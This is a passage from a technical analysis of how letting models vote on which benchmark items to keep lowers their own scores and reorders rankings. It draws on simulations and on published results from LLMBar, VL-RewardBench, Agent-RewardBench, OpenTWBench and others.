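With the original votes, $r_e = 0$ and $r_l = 1$, which gives the earlier formula. Suppose instead that a new run gets half of the $e$ pairs and 70% of the $l$ pairs right, with the other numbers as before. The penalty shrinks from 7.6 points to 1.4. If the new run gets 80% of the $e$ pairs and 50% of the $l$ pairs right, the penalty becomes negative, and $m$ scores 2.4 points higher with its vote than without it. That would be odd for a rerun, since a model tends to repeat its mistakes, but it is possible under this formula, unlike the earlier one.

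A new prompt can change a judge's verdicts more than a rerun does. Yagubyan rewrote the judging prompt without changing its meaning, and the majority verdict changed in a quarter of the cases, though the test covered only ten questions. Changing the prompt may not remove the whole penalty, however. On a coding benchmark, Li found that about a third of it remained when the models answered in a different prompt format.

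Replacing the model has a similar effect. If a developer updates the model behind a product name, the new version may share only some of the old version's mistakes, so its score on the kept set can rise even if its overall accuracy doesn't improve. Clark and colleagues' search program gained 19 points this way when it received a new body of text. The guarantee also fails if the model voted on a different task from the one on the test, as on MedPRMBench.

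Changing a pair's text or label after the vote can affect the proof. Discarding pairs doesn't, provided the reviewers' decisions don't depend on which models voted, because the result is the same as if they had removed those pairs from the candidate pool beforehand. But if reviewers swap a wrong label on a kept pair, a deterministic filter model that had failed the pair now gets it right. In the example, correcting 10 such labels among the 200 kept pairs would raise F's score from 0% to 5%.

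Edits made after the vote, such as the corrections to LLMBar's answers, make the voting model's score harder to predict, because the model then judges text it hasn't voted on. MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the general-knowledge test MMLU, changed its questions more thoroughly. It used eight models to filter four-option questions, then expanded the questions to up to ten options, so a model that picked a wrong option in the vote may face several new wrong ones.

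## How large the loss is and which related models share it

Li's proof gives the direction of the own-vote penalty but not its size. If a model's vote rarely decides whether an item stays, the penalty could be too small to matter. To measure it, Li simulated filtering with archived results for each model on each item. One archive covers BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 programming tasks, and has results for more than 120 models. The other covers MMLU, and Li used 75 systems from it.

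The simulation draws 100 random panels of each size and applies rules from real benchmarks. BigCodeBench-Hard, a published subset, kept a task if fewer than half of the panel solved it. MMLU-Pro dropped a question if more than half of its eight filter models answered it correctly.

For each panel member, Li filters the test pairs twice, using the same outside model from another line both times. In one run the outside model replaces the member, and in the other it replaces a different member, so the member being tested still votes. The penalty is the difference between that member's scores on the two sets of pairs kept after filtering. Because the outside model votes in both runs, most of its effect on the difficulty of the set should cancel out.

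A member of an eight-voter panel lost 4.07 points on BigCodeBench (95% interval 3.71 to 4.37) and 6.48 points on MMLU. The loss fell to 0.39 points with 96 voters on BigCodeBench and to 1.03 points with 64 voters on MMLU. With four voters, the MMLU loss was almost 10 points.

The penalty shrinks as the panel grows because fewer items depend on any one vote. On a panel of eight, the other seven members can produce eight possible counts of right answers, and the eighth member's vote decides the outcome at only one of them. On a panel of 96, it is one of 96 counts. If items were spread evenly over the counts, doubling the panel would halve the penalty.

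On BigCodeBench, the penalty roughly halved each time the panel size doubled. The penalty multiplied by the panel size stayed between 32 and 38 for panels of 4 to 96. The penalty fell more slowly on MMLU, where this product rose from 39 with four voters to 66 with 64. At 64 voters the MMLU penalty was 1.03 points, but it would have been about 0.6 if it had halved with each doubling.

These are averages over random panels and members, and the interval accounts only for uncertainty from sampling tasks. A particular model on a particular panel could lose much more or less. The penalty also depends on the prompt. When the models voted and were scored on BigCodeBench's shorter prompts, the penalty at eight voters was between 3.1 and 3.6 points.

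A large panel protects less against the votes of a model's relatives than against the model's own vote. When Li replaced a member together with the other voters from its line, the combined MMLU penalty was about 10 points on panels of four and 1.7 points on panels of 64. At 64 voters, the relatives added about 0.6 points to the member's own 1.03. The relatives' contribution didn't shrink along with the member's own because larger random panels also contained more models from the same line.

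### A different prompt, or a model that never voted

BigCodeBench gives each task both a detailed description inside the code and a shorter instruction in ordinary language. Li used panel members' answers to the detailed prompts as votes, then scored the members on their answers to the short prompts. With eight voters, members lost 1.24 points on the short prompts, compared with 4.05 points on the answers used as votes. Scores for ten models on neither panel barely changed, so the members' excess loss on the short prompts was 1.22 points (1.04 to 1.41).

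Across panels of 4 to 64, and with the roles of the prompts reversed, the loss on the other format was 31 to 34% of the loss on the answers used in the vote. About two thirds of the penalty therefore came from mistakes tied to one wording of the task, and the rest presumably came from weaknesses that the model shows under both wordings. If judges behave like these coding models, a new prompt would recover most of the lost score.

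Models that never vote can lose points too. For each of seven model lines, Li compared two panels of eight models. The concentrated panel had four members from the line. For the spread panel, Li kept one of those four and replaced the other three with models of similar strength from other lines. The line's non-voting models scored 0.66 points lower (0.51 to 0.80) on the concentrated panel's set than on the spread panel's, relative to similar models from lines with the same seats on both panels. The loss was clear for six lines, at 0.33 to almost 1 point, but not for Mistral.

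Before running the experiment, Li had decided to call an effect below one point small, and the measured effect was 0.66 points. That figure understates the loss from having relatives on a panel, because even the spread panel kept one of them. Li also took the votes from one prompt format and the scores from the other. If relatives' losses depend on the prompt as much as members' own losses do, relatives would lose more when the formats match.

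*M-GATE* found larger losses in a test of whether models can detect a grammatical error in a sentence. Linguists wrote sentences and submitted only those that at least two of five models got wrong: Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-4o, Llama 4 Maverick, Grok 4.1 Fast and DeepSeek V3.1. To check for bias, the builders rescored each of these developers' models on the sentences that at least two of the other four got wrong.

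The scores are Matthews correlation coefficients, where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Meta's models gained 0.11 relative to the rest of the field on the sentences that qualified without Meta's vote, while DeepSeek's and xAI's gained 0.07. On a balanced yes-or-no test, a gain of 0.07 is about 3.5 percentage points of accuracy for a model whose answers are split evenly between yes and no.

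Grok 4.1 Fast isn't on the leaderboard, so xAI's whole gain comes from related models that weren't on the panel, such as Grok 4.3. Excluding the panel member made little difference for the other two developers, leaving gains of 0.12 for Meta and 0.06 for DeepSeek. But Google's models gained only 0.02, and OpenAI's lost 0.01. One possible reason for OpenAI's result is that GPT-4o is much older than most of the OpenAI models on the leaderboard, and the newer models may no longer make the same mistakes.

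The check removes sentences that were included because a developer's model failed on them, but it can't restore sentences that were excluded because the model succeeded on them. It also can't undo the effect of the builders' use of Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 to break ties in the final selection.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* linked shared mistakes to a common base architecture and similar size, as well as a shared developer. Two of the most closely related models, a Llama-3.2 model that handles images and a text-only Llama-3.1 model, gave the same answer 97% of the time when both were wrong.

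### The Llama-2 models and MMLU-Pro

Four of MMLU-Pro's eight filter models were Llama-2 models (7B, 13B and their chat variants). The other four were Mistral-7B, Gemma-7B, Yi-6B and Yi-6B-Chat. MMLU-Pro removed a question if at least five of the eight models answered it correctly, so any question that all four Llama-2 models got wrong stayed in the benchmark. A question they all got right was removed only if at least one other model also got it right.

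Li found 6,580 of the 14,042 original MMLU questions in MMLU-Pro. The original votes aren't available, but archived MMLU results exist for five of the filter models. Li matched each of these five with models that weren't used in the filtering and whose overall accuracy was within about three points of its own, then measured how much further the filter model fell behind them on the surviving questions.

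The five models lost 1.68 points on average (1.39 to 1.97). Li repeated the calculation with 53,130 groups of five uninvolved systems, and no group lost as much. Llama-2-13b lost the most, at 5.36 points, followed by Llama-2-7b at 2.02. Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B lost about one point each, and Yi-6B gained 1.06.

Yi-6B's gain is consistent with the proof that a model's own vote can't help it, because Li compared different systems on one finished set, using other runs of the filter models. Yi-6B may have gained because the Llama-2 models failed questions that it could answer, which kept those questions in the set.

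The evidence is weaker for MMLU-Pro's own expanded version of the questions. Six filter models lost an average of 1.57 points there (0.63 to 2.60), but 687 of 5,005 groups of uninvolved systems, or about 14%, lost at least as much. MMLU-Pro's builders also reviewed the questions after the vote, and Li couldn't separate the effect of that review from that of the panel.

Models that others had derived from Llama-2 also lost ground. Li added 79 descendants of the filter models to the comparison and looked for reversals, pairs in which one system was clearly ahead on all the questions but clearly behind on the surviving ones. After adjusting for the number of comparisons, Li found 36 reversals among 11,781 pairs. In every one, the system that fell behind was a descendant of Llama-2-7b or Llama-2-13b.

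A looser count includes any change of order, however small the gap. Among 770 pairs of a Llama-2-7b descendant and an unrelated system, 315 changed order. Random sets of questions with a similar mix of subjects, difficulty and correct answer letters produced only 34 to 44 changes. Those sets were slightly easier than the surviving questions, which may explain some of the difference but is unlikely to explain one this large.

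### What one vote cost each model in OpenTWBench

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)*, published enough figures to calculate how much voting on which questions to keep lowers individual models' scores. For the part of the benchmark with four-option questions about everyday life in Taiwan, they tested seven open models on 2,665 questions and kept the 1,696 that at least one model got wrong.

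They also ran a leave-one-out test, selecting the questions with six of the models and scoring the seventh on the result. Llama-3.3-70B scored 52.9% on the 1,505 questions chosen without it and 46.9% on the final 1,696. The 191 extra questions are in the final set only because Llama-3.3-70B failed them, since the other six models all got them right. It answered about 796 questions correctly in both sets, so its score is lower on the final set because that set is larger.

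The same comparison works for the other models in the two tables that Huang and colleagues give:

| Model | Score on the set chosen without it | Questions kept by its failure alone | Final score | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Large-675B | 75.4% | 17 | 74.6% | 0.8 |
| Nemotron-Super-120B | 56.1% | 53 | 54.3% | 1.8 |
| gemma-4-31B | 61.3% | 63 | 59.0% | 2.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 54.2% | 74 | 51.8% | 2.4 |
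| Gemma-3-27B | 56.3% | 97 | 53.1% | 3.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 52.9% | 191 | 46.9% | 6.0 |

Neither table lists the seventh model, Llama-3.1-405B. The six listed models account for 495 questions, so at least 29% of the benchmark's questions are there only because one model failed them. The strongest listed model lost the least and the weakest lost the most, because a model that makes more mistakes usually makes more that no other model makes.

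These losses differ slightly from own-vote penalties because Huang and colleagues used only the other six models, without adding an outside model as the seventh. An outside model would have added questions that only it got wrong. Llama-3.3-70B would probably have got most of those right, since it correctly answered 969 of the 1,160 questions that the other six all got right. Its own-vote penalty was therefore probably somewhat more than 6 points.

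The rule does not change how the seven voters rank against each other. It dropped 969 questions that all seven had answered correctly, so each lost the same number of right answers. The bias appears in comparisons between a voter and an outside model.

Huang and colleagues tested one model that was not used in the filter, Qwen3.8-27B. It scored 72.0% on the full 2,665 questions, just behind gemma-4-31B at 73.9%. On the final set both scored 59.0%. They take this tie as evidence that the ranking survived the filter, but gemma-4-31B lost its lead. It had answered all 969 dropped questions correctly, while Qwen's two scores imply that Qwen missed about 50 of them. If the filter had also used Qwen's answers, those 50 questions would have stayed in the benchmark, and gemma-4-31B would lead by about 60% to 57%.

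Huang and colleagues nevertheless report "near-zero transfer bias" for mid-ranked models. They base this on a different quantity, the gap between the held-out model's score and the average score of the six models used to choose the questions. For Llama-3.3-70B, this gap is only −1.8 points.

On the full set of questions, however, Llama-3.3-70B was about 8 points behind the average of the other six. Leaving it out of the vote closed most of that gap, because the questions then reflected only the other models' failures. All six listed models did better relative to the others when held out. For the weaker ones, the gap is small because their lower ability roughly cancels out the advantage of not voting.

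### Whether the sizes carry over to preference pairs

All of these measurements come from tests of questions, sentences or code. We can expect a reward model to lose the same 4 to 6.5 points by voting on a panel of eight only if a similar share of the kept pairs depends on its vote. For example, if it would score 50% with an outside model voting in its place, then by the formula for the own-vote penalty, it loses 4 points when the pairs its vote adds or removes amount to 8% of the kept set.

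A stricter rule can make that share much larger. VL-RewardBench's unanimous rule leaves each voting model with a score of zero, so the model's penalty is the entire score it would have had on a test set built with an outside model voting in its place. That could easily be tens of points.

The losses of related models on questions will carry over to preference pairs only if those models also share mistakes on the pairs. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured shared mistakes among prompted judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*. Their main group had ten judges: five open models with two prompts each. On pairs from RewardBench 2, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means they are identical.

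On RewardBench 2, judges from the same model family shared fewer errors than judges from different families, with a correlation 0.08 lower. On UltraFeedback, another collection of preference pairs, the same-family correlation was 0.19 higher. Each family supplied only one model, so these figures compare one model under two prompts with two different models. The one-third carry-over between prompts that Li found in coding may therefore be quite different for judges, and may vary from one set of pairs to another.

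Very closely related models seem to share mistakes on pairs. Two judges trained from the same Qwen model, differing only in the random seed, had an error correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models.

Strong judges from different developers shared many errors. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each got 91 to 93% of 400 RewardBench 2 pairs right, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. In a larger group that also included three Gemini models, errors were about as correlated between judges from different developers (0.42) as among the Gemini models (0.40). The correlation between these strong judges and the small open ones was only 0.07.

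If a builder filtered pairs with one of these strong judges, the other strong judges might lose nearly as much as models related to the filter, while small open judges might lose very little. Excluding the filter developer's models from the leaderboard would then leave many affected models on it. But Hossain and colleagues tested only prompted judges. Many reward models share a base model or training data, so their errors could overlap in other ways.

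## What the scores show in filtered reward model benchmarks

LLMBar, Agent-RewardBench and VL-RewardBench all include scores for models whose judgments were used to filter their test pairs. When such a model scores low, the filter may have removed the pairs the model gets right, or the model may be a poor judge of that kind of pair. Scores on unfiltered pairs help to distinguish these causes, but only VL-RewardBench, of the three, has them.

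### ChatGPT and other judges on LLMBar

Zeng and colleagues ran their tests in 2023 with models that are now long out of date, but the scores are still useful as historical evidence because ChatGPT voted in the filter and the other judges didn't. The scores below come from the plain prompt, where the judge only picks the better answer and gives no explanation. Each judge saw every pair in both orders. The Adversarial score is the average of the four subset scores, so the 46 pairs in Manual carry the same total weight as the 134 in Neighbor. ChatGPT appears twice because Zeng and colleagues tested both the March 2023 (0301) and June 2023 (0613) versions.

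| Model | Natural | Adversarial | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 93.5% | 73.1% | 20.4 |
| PaLM2 | 82.0% | 60.7% | 21.3 |
| ChatGPT-0301 | 82.5% | 39.0% | 43.5 |
| ChatGPT-0613 | 79.0% | 32.0% | 47.0 |
| LLaMA-2-70B-Chat | 77.0% | 32.6% | 44.4 |
| AlpacaFarm reward model, human labels | 70.0% | 38.0% | 32.0 |
| AlpacaFarm reward model, LLM labels | 68.0% | 31.1% | 36.9 |

PaLM2, a Google model, did about as well as ChatGPT on Natural. On Adversarial, it scored 22 points higher than the March version of ChatGPT and 29 points higher than the June version. We would expect this if filtering had lowered ChatGPT's score much more than PaLM2's. But Natural has only 100 pairs, so each score on it has a sampling error of about 4 points. Natural is also not a sample of the pool that the Adversarial pairs came from. The builders designed the Adversarial candidates to mislead judges, and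 PaLM2 may have been better than ChatGPT at judging them even before filtering.

The scores of Meta's LLaMA-2-70B-Chat are the main evidence against attributing the low Adversarial scores to the filter. The model didn't vote in the filter, yet it scored 2 points below ChatGPT-0613 on Natural and less than a point above it on Adversarial, so a judge could do this badly without having voted. The simplest explanation is that the weaker chat models of 2023 tended to prefer polished, detailed answers, and that the builders had designed the rejected answers to exploit this preference. The pairs were not especially hard for people. Two experts who hadn't seen the labels judged a sample of 60 and agreed on 57.

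The filter could still have lowered LLaMA-2's score even if LLaMA-2 and ChatGPT prefer the same kinds of responses. If the two models make many of the same mistakes, a filter that keeps the pairs ChatGPT gets wrong also keeps many that LLaMA-2 gets wrong. LLaMA-2's score on the candidate pool may be well above 32.6%.

The subset scores don't settle whether ChatGPT was penalised for its own votes in the filtering. PaLM2's lead over ChatGPT-0613 is largest, at 37.5 points, on GPTInst, where ChatGPT wrote all the rejected answers. ChatGPT may have favoured its own writing, but LLaMA-2 did even worse on that subset, with 25.5% against ChatGPT's 29.3%. On GPTOut, where GPT-4 wrote the rejected answers, LLaMA-2 led ChatGPT-0613 by 12 points. That would fit such a penalty, but the subset has only 47 pairs and ChatGPT-0301 scored almost the same as LLaMA-2.

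### Verdicts that depend on the order

ChatGPT-0613 and LLaMA-2 reached nearly the same average in different ways. Zeng and colleagues also report how often each judge gave the same verdict in both orders. Together with the accuracy, this is enough to calculate how often a judge was right both times, wrong both times, or changed its verdict when the answers swapped places. On the Adversarial part, the shares are:

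| Model | Right in both orders | Verdict changes with the order | Wrong in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-0613 | 9% | 46% | 45% |
| ChatGPT-0301 | 13% | 52% | 35% |
| LLaMA-2-70B-Chat | 20% | 25% | 55% |
| PaLM2 | 48% | 25% | 27% |

On Natural, ChatGPT-0613 was right in both orders on 63% of pairs and LLaMA-2 on 64%. On Adversarial, LLaMA-2 was right in both orders about twice as often as ChatGPT-0613.

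LLMBar's voting rule would produce this pattern, because it removes most of the pairs that ChatGPT reliably gets right but keeps four-to-four splits. The remaining pairs should therefore include many on which ChatGPT's verdict depends on the order of the two responses.

Another possible reason is that ChatGPT relied more on position whenever a pair was difficult. Its order-dependent share on Natural was already 32% for the June version and 25% for the March version, compared with 26% for LLaMA-2. But LLaMA-2's share hardly changed between the two parts, while ChatGPT's rose by 14 and 27 points. I think this is the best sign in the LLMBar scores that the filter removed some of ChatGPT's successes, though it doesn't show how large the penalty is.

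Results with a different prompt give some evidence against a large penalty. On coding tasks, Li found that about two thirds of the penalty disappeared when models answered in a different format. If the penalty here behaved the same way, a new prompt should have helped ChatGPT more than the outside models. Zeng and colleagues' strongest prompt adds general rules and has the judge write its own criteria and reference answer before deciding. It raised ChatGPT's Adversarial scores by only 5 to 7 points, compared with 9 for PaLM2 and 11 for LLaMA-2. However, the four judges in the filter already used different prompts, so the surviving pairs tend to mislead ChatGPT under several wordings, and one more may not help much.

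### Reward models, and the builders' own warning

The filtering did not use votes from either AlpacaFarm reward model, yet both scored below 40% on Adversarial. The model trained on LLM labels scored lower than the one trained on human labels, by 7 points on Adversarial and 2 on Natural. The gap is largest on Neighbor (17.9% versus 38.1%) and reverses on GPTOut (59.6% versus 51.1%). Because Neighbor has the most pairs, counting every pair equally would widen the Adversarial gap to 11 points (about 26% versus 37%).

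The judges in the filter also came from AlpacaFarm, so the reward model may have learned some of their preferences from the labels. If so, a reward model could score lower on a filtered set because of the source of its training labels, even if it shares no base model with a voter. The evidence for this is thin, though, because SteamSHP, a preference model from outside the AlpacaFarm project, also averaged 31.1% on Adversarial.

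Zeng and colleagues warn, in a note under their main chart, that filtering against ChatGPT makes the Adversarial part of LLMBar harder for judges based on ChatGPT, but they don't estimate how much harder. They also report that judges and prompts score similarly on three older test sets but differ widely on LLMBar, which they take as support for using LLMBar to choose a judge. Using ChatGPT as the filter may have caused part of that spread.

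### Negation and the version of ChatGPT that voted

Zeng and colleagues built a smaller test, Negation, with the same kind of filter. They started with an instruction and a good answer, and had GPT-4 write an unhelpful answer. They then prefixed the instruction with a request for an unhelpful answer, which makes GPT-4's answer the correct choice. They filtered the pairs against ChatGPT and checked them by hand, then made a control set called Normal by dropping the prefix and reversing the labels.

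With a prompt that lists general rules for judging, every judge scored at least 97.5% on Normal. On Negation, GPT-4 scored 97.5%, ChatGPT-0301 84.7%, PaLM2 80.5%, ChatGPT-0613 20.3% and LLaMA-2 5.9%. The percentages are consistent with a set of 59 pairs, so the gap between ChatGPT-0301 and ChatGPT-0613, released about three months apart, would equal 38 pairs.

A judge that ignores the prefix will pick the helpful answer and score close to zero. LLaMA-2 apparently did this on nearly every pair. It had no vote in the filtering, and nothing about the task suggests that it would have noticed the prefix much more often on the discarded pairs, so its low score probably reflects a real weakness. ChatGPT-0613's low score could come from the same weakness, from its vote in the filtering, or from both.

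The result also depends heavily on the prompt. When the judges had to explain their reasoning before choosing, ChatGPT-0301's score fell from 84.7% to 29.7%, while ChatGPT-0613's rose to 33.1%. Zeng and colleagues found that ChatGPT-0301's explanations often ignored the prefix and gave reasons for choosing the helpful answer.

Zeng and colleagues say the four judges used for filtering were based on ChatGPT but don't specify the version. They used the June version by default for scoring, though they may have used a different one for filtering. AlpacaFarm came out in May 2023, before the June version existed, but its prompts could run on that version or an earlier one.

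The filter dropped any pair on which most votes were right. The March version gets 85% of the kept Negation pairs right, so it is unlikely to have cast those votes with a similar prompt, and the June version is the more likely voter on Negation. But the March version could also have voted if the judges in the filter reasoned before they answered. The two versions' scores on the Adversarial part are too close to show which one voted. "ChatGPT" is too vague a description of a filter model, because one version's score can be a very poor guide to another's.

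### The three filter models in Agent-RewardBench

*Agent-RewardBench* reports scores for its three filter models and three outside models of similar size. The total score is the average over seven tasks: two on perception, three on planning and two on safety.

| Model | Voted | Perception | Planning | Safety | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixtral-12B | Yes | 63.1% | 31.8% | 23.8% | 38.5% |
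| InternVL2-8B | Yes | 53.6% | 45.3% | 35.0% | 44.8% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | Yes | 57.7% | 45.7% | 45.9% | 49.2% |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | No | 53.5% | 50.6% | 38.0% | 47.8% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | No | 57.5% | 51.8% | 38.7% | 49.7% |
| Phi-3.5-vision | No | 52.8% | 47.8% | 51.9% | 50.4% |

The filter models average 44.2% and the outside models 49.3%. Pixtral accounts for over half of this gap. Without it, the filter models average 47.0%, and LLaVA-OneVision alone scores about the same as the outside models. The totals are also noisy because only 182 safety pairs determine two sevenths of each one. Phi-3.5-vision has the highest total of the six mainly because it scored near chance on safety, where most models scored below chance.

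The filter models trail by 9 points on planning and 8 on safety, but lead by more than 3 on perception. A simple own-vote penalty should lower their scores on all three. The builders selected mainly medium-difficulty pairs, which may have kept the penalty small, but that doesn't explain why the penalty would appear only in some tasks.

Pixtral's results are especially uneven. On web planning, where the model must recognise the right next step, it scored 18.9%, the lowest of the twelve models in the table. The next lowest scored 37.6%. On web perception, which involves locating items on a page, Pixtral had the highest score in the table at 76.5%, compared with 72.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

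On web planning, Pixtral consistently preferred the worse answer. This may be partly because its vote helped select pairs that it fails. But it may also have had a weakness in web planning, since outside models scored just as far below chance on other tasks. On web safety, which tests whether models fall for deceptive pop-ups, GPT-4o scored 17.5% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 15.0%.

When the builders checked that the difficulty carried over to other models, they left the filter models out of the average. This avoided a circular result, but it also left out how much further the filter models' scores fell than other models' scores, which would reveal a penalty.

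The benchmark's test of practical usefulness used five reward models to guide an agent's search on web tasks. The agent's success correlated very closely with the reward models' benchmark scores (r = 0.98), but none of the five had voted in the filter, so this result also can't show whether the filter models' scores are too low.

### VL-RewardBench and its unfiltered samples

Neither LLMBar nor *Agent-RewardBench* reports the filter models' accuracy on the candidate pool, although it could be calculated from their votes. Without it, very different explanations fit the same scores. If ChatGPT were the only filter model and its failures made up LLMBar's Adversarial part, PaLM2's 60.7% there would be consistent with the two models being equally good, each scoring 70% on the pool, with shared failures on about 12% of pairs. It would also be consistent with PaLM2 being 30 points better, scoring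 65% to ChatGPT's 35%, with shared failures on about 26% of pairs.

Li and colleagues come much closer to providing the missing figure for VL-RewardBench. They drew two random samples from the source datasets, one with equal numbers from each dataset and one that matches the benchmark's mix. Their results include Qwen2-VL-7B, one of the four filter models. They also include the general version of LLaVA-OneVision-7B, whereas the filter used a version trained for single images. The scores on filtered pairs average the general and hallucination parts equally and leave out the reasoning pairs, which no panel filtered.

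| Model | Link to the panel | Equal sample | Matched sample | Filtered pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | Voted | 68.6% | 66.5% | 25.3% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | Sibling voted | 66.1% | 66.6% | 26.2% |
| Molmo-7B | Did not vote | 59.6% | 62.8% | 31.5% |
| InternVL2-8B | Did not vote | 70.2% | 67.3% | 38.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Did not vote | 95.3% | 96.0% | 53.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Did not vote | 95.5% | 95.2% | 61.6% |

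Qwen2-VL-7B and InternVL2-8B scored within 2 points of each other on both random samples, but InternVL2 led by 13 points on the filtered pairs. Molmo-7B was 4 to 9 points behind Qwen2-VL-7B on the random samples and 6 points ahead on the filtered pairs. Qwen2-VL-7B therefore lost 10 to 15 points more than these two outside models, depending on the model and the sample. This is the clearest sign of a filter penalty in the three benchmarks, although it comes from few models and Li and colleagues don't give the sizes of the random samples.

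The total drop from the random samples would be a misleading measure of the penalty. Gemini 1.5 Flash had no vote, yet it fell 42 points from the matched sample, slightly more than Qwen2-VL-7B. It started at 96%, so it had much further to fall. Comparing Qwen2-VL-7B with InternVL2 is more informative because they started at almost the same level.

Li and colleagues present the wider gaps on filtered pairs as an advantage, interpreting them as better separation between models. The two Gemini models, for example, were within a point of each other on the random samples and 7.9 points apart on the filtered pairs. But the same filter also produced the 13-point gap between InternVL2 and Qwen2-VL-7B, probably because one of those two models voted in the filtering.

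Qwen2-VL-7B's score also directly measures how much a model can recover when it judges the same pairs again. The filter kept only pairs that every model on the panel failed, so Qwen2-VL-7B had failed all 932 by majority vote. When Li and colleagues later scored it with the same prompt, it got about 201 right, or 22% if every pair counts equally. The answers were in random order each time, and the final verdict came from five runs instead of three. About a fifth of its failures were therefore unstable. If Li and colleagues had scored the original votes, Qwen2-VL-7B would have trailed InternVL2 by about 40 points on this count instead of 18.

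The loss is uneven across the two filtered parts. On the general pairs, Qwen2-VL-7B scored 31.6%, about the same as outside models of similar size, which ranged from 28.0% to 35.6%. On the hallucination pairs, it scored 19.1%, while the same outside models ranged from 22.4% to 41.1%. Phi-3.5-Vision, which didn't vote, did almost as badly at 22.4%. Qwen2-VL-7B may have done better on the general pairs because its verdicts there were less stable, so it got more of them right when it judged them again.

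LLaVA-OneVision-7B lost nearly as much as Qwen2-VL-7B, even though the scored version never voted. Its score fell 40 points from the matched sample, while InternVL2, which started less than a point ahead, fell 29. Li measured a loss of only 0.66 points for a related model on coding tasks, but the relationship here is unusually close. LLaVA-OneVision-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B also use the same 7B language model, Qwen2, so this family had two of the four votes. Molmo-7B also uses Qwen2 and may have lost some points for that reason. InternVL2, which uses a different language model, had the smallest drop of the four small models.

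InternVL2 and Qwen2-VL-7B had the opposite roles on *Agent-RewardBench*, where InternVL2 voted in the filtering and Qwen2-VL-7B didn't. Qwen2-VL-7B scored 49.7% and InternVL2 scored 44.8%, so each model scored lower than the other on the benchmark it had helped to filter. Both results are consistent with a penalty for helping to filter, but Qwen2-VL-7B may have scored higher on *Agent-RewardBench* because it is better at reading web pages. It led by 8 to 16 points on the three web tasks, while InternVL2 was ahead on travel planning and on recognising objects in indoor scenes.

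Even the random samples can't isolate the effect of Qwen2-VL-7B's own vote. LLaVA-OneVision's vote may account for some of the 10 to 15 points, because both models are built on Qwen2 and a pair that misleads one may well mislead the other. Separating the two effects would take a second kept set, built from the same pool with an outside model voting in place of Qwen2-VL-7B.

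## How the choice of filter model changes the ranking of other models

Filtering can also change the ranking of models that weren't used in the filter and aren't related to any model that was, because one model may share more mistakes with the filter model than another of equal quality does.

The choice of filter model can reverse the ranking of two other models, even when neither took part in the filtering. Suppose filter model F gets 200 of 1,000 pairs wrong, and only those 200 are kept. Model A gets 150 of the 1,000 pairs wrong, including 100 of the kept pairs. Model B gets 200 wrong, including 80 of the kept pairs. A leads by 85% to 80% on the full pool, but B leads by 60% to 50% on the kept set. Now suppose the filter is model G, which also gets 200 pairs wrong, including 60 that A gets wrong and 100 that B gets wrong. On G's kept set, A leads by 70% to 50%.

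Measuring how often this happens with real models requires filtering the same test set with many models in turn, which Phang and colleagues did with 18 language models on four tasks.

### Eighteen filter models on the same test sets

In two of the tasks, MNLI and SNLI, the model must decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither, so guessing scores about 33%. The other two, Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, are multiple-choice tests of common sense. The 18 models include versions of BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, and none has more than about 1.5 billion parameters. They are tiny by current standards, but the design is still useful because each model served as the filter once and all 18 were then scored on each of the resulting tests.

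The filtering algorithm was AFLite, which doesn't use the filter model's own answers. It measures how easily a simple classifier can find the right answer from the filter model's internal representation of an example. Phang and colleagues adapted it to test data as follows:

1. They briefly trained the filter model on part of the task's training data (10% for MNLI and SNLI, 5,000 examples for the other two tasks). The model then turned every training and test example into a list of numbers.
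2. They trained a simple classifier on the lists for a random selection of training examples (50,000 for MNLI). The classifier labelled the other training examples and all the test examples. They repeated this 64 times with new random selections.
3. For each test example, they calculated the share of the 64 classifiers that had labelled it correctly. They removed the example if this share was at least 75%, which means 48 classifiers.
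4. They also removed the most predictable training examples, up to 10,000 per round for MNLI, so that the next classifiers had to learn from harder material. They then started another round, and stopped once a round found too few predictable training examples to remove.

The original algorithm filters a dataset before it is split into training and test data. The modified version never trains its classifiers on the test examples, and it can remove any number of them in a single round. The first round usually removed more than half of the test set, and stronger filter models tended to remove more.

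Phang and colleagues then trained all 18 models fully and separately on the ordinary training data and scored them on every kept set. They averaged the results over three training runs and three filtering runs.

Stronger filter models generally produced harder tests for all models. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI test set, but none scored above 45% on the set filtered with the strongest model, a large version of DeBERTa. Scores on Cosmos QA and SocialIQA fell less, and most models stayed far above chance even with the strongest filters.

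The ranking of models changed with the filter model, even when Phang and colleagues excluded cases in which the scored model and the filter model had the same base. On MNLI and SNLI, strong filters scrambled the order. On the other two tasks, stronger models still tended to rank higher, but the exact order varied with the filter. A model fell several places on a test filtered with its own base, unless it was already near the bottom.

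### Distortion or noise

Phang and colleagues suggest two explanations for the unstable rankings. Filtering may distort the comparison between models, which would make the filtered sets unreliable for ranking. Alternatively, strong filter models may leave mostly examples that are very hard for all the models being ranked, so that these models are close to guessing and their order is due to chance.

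The unfiltered scores somewhat support the second reading. On MNLI, the seven strongest models were within 1.7 points of each other before any filtering, so a model could drop six places by losing less than 2 points. On Cosmos QA, the same seven models were spread over 13 points, and their order changed less.

Filtering also makes each score noisier. If a model has accuracy $p$ on $n$ examples, the sampling error of its score is

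$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

The sampling error of a model's accuracy $p$ grows as $p$ falls from 90% towards 50%, and as the number of examples $n$ shrinks. If a filter kept one fifth of the examples and a model's accuracy fell from 90% to 40%, its sampling error would more than triple.

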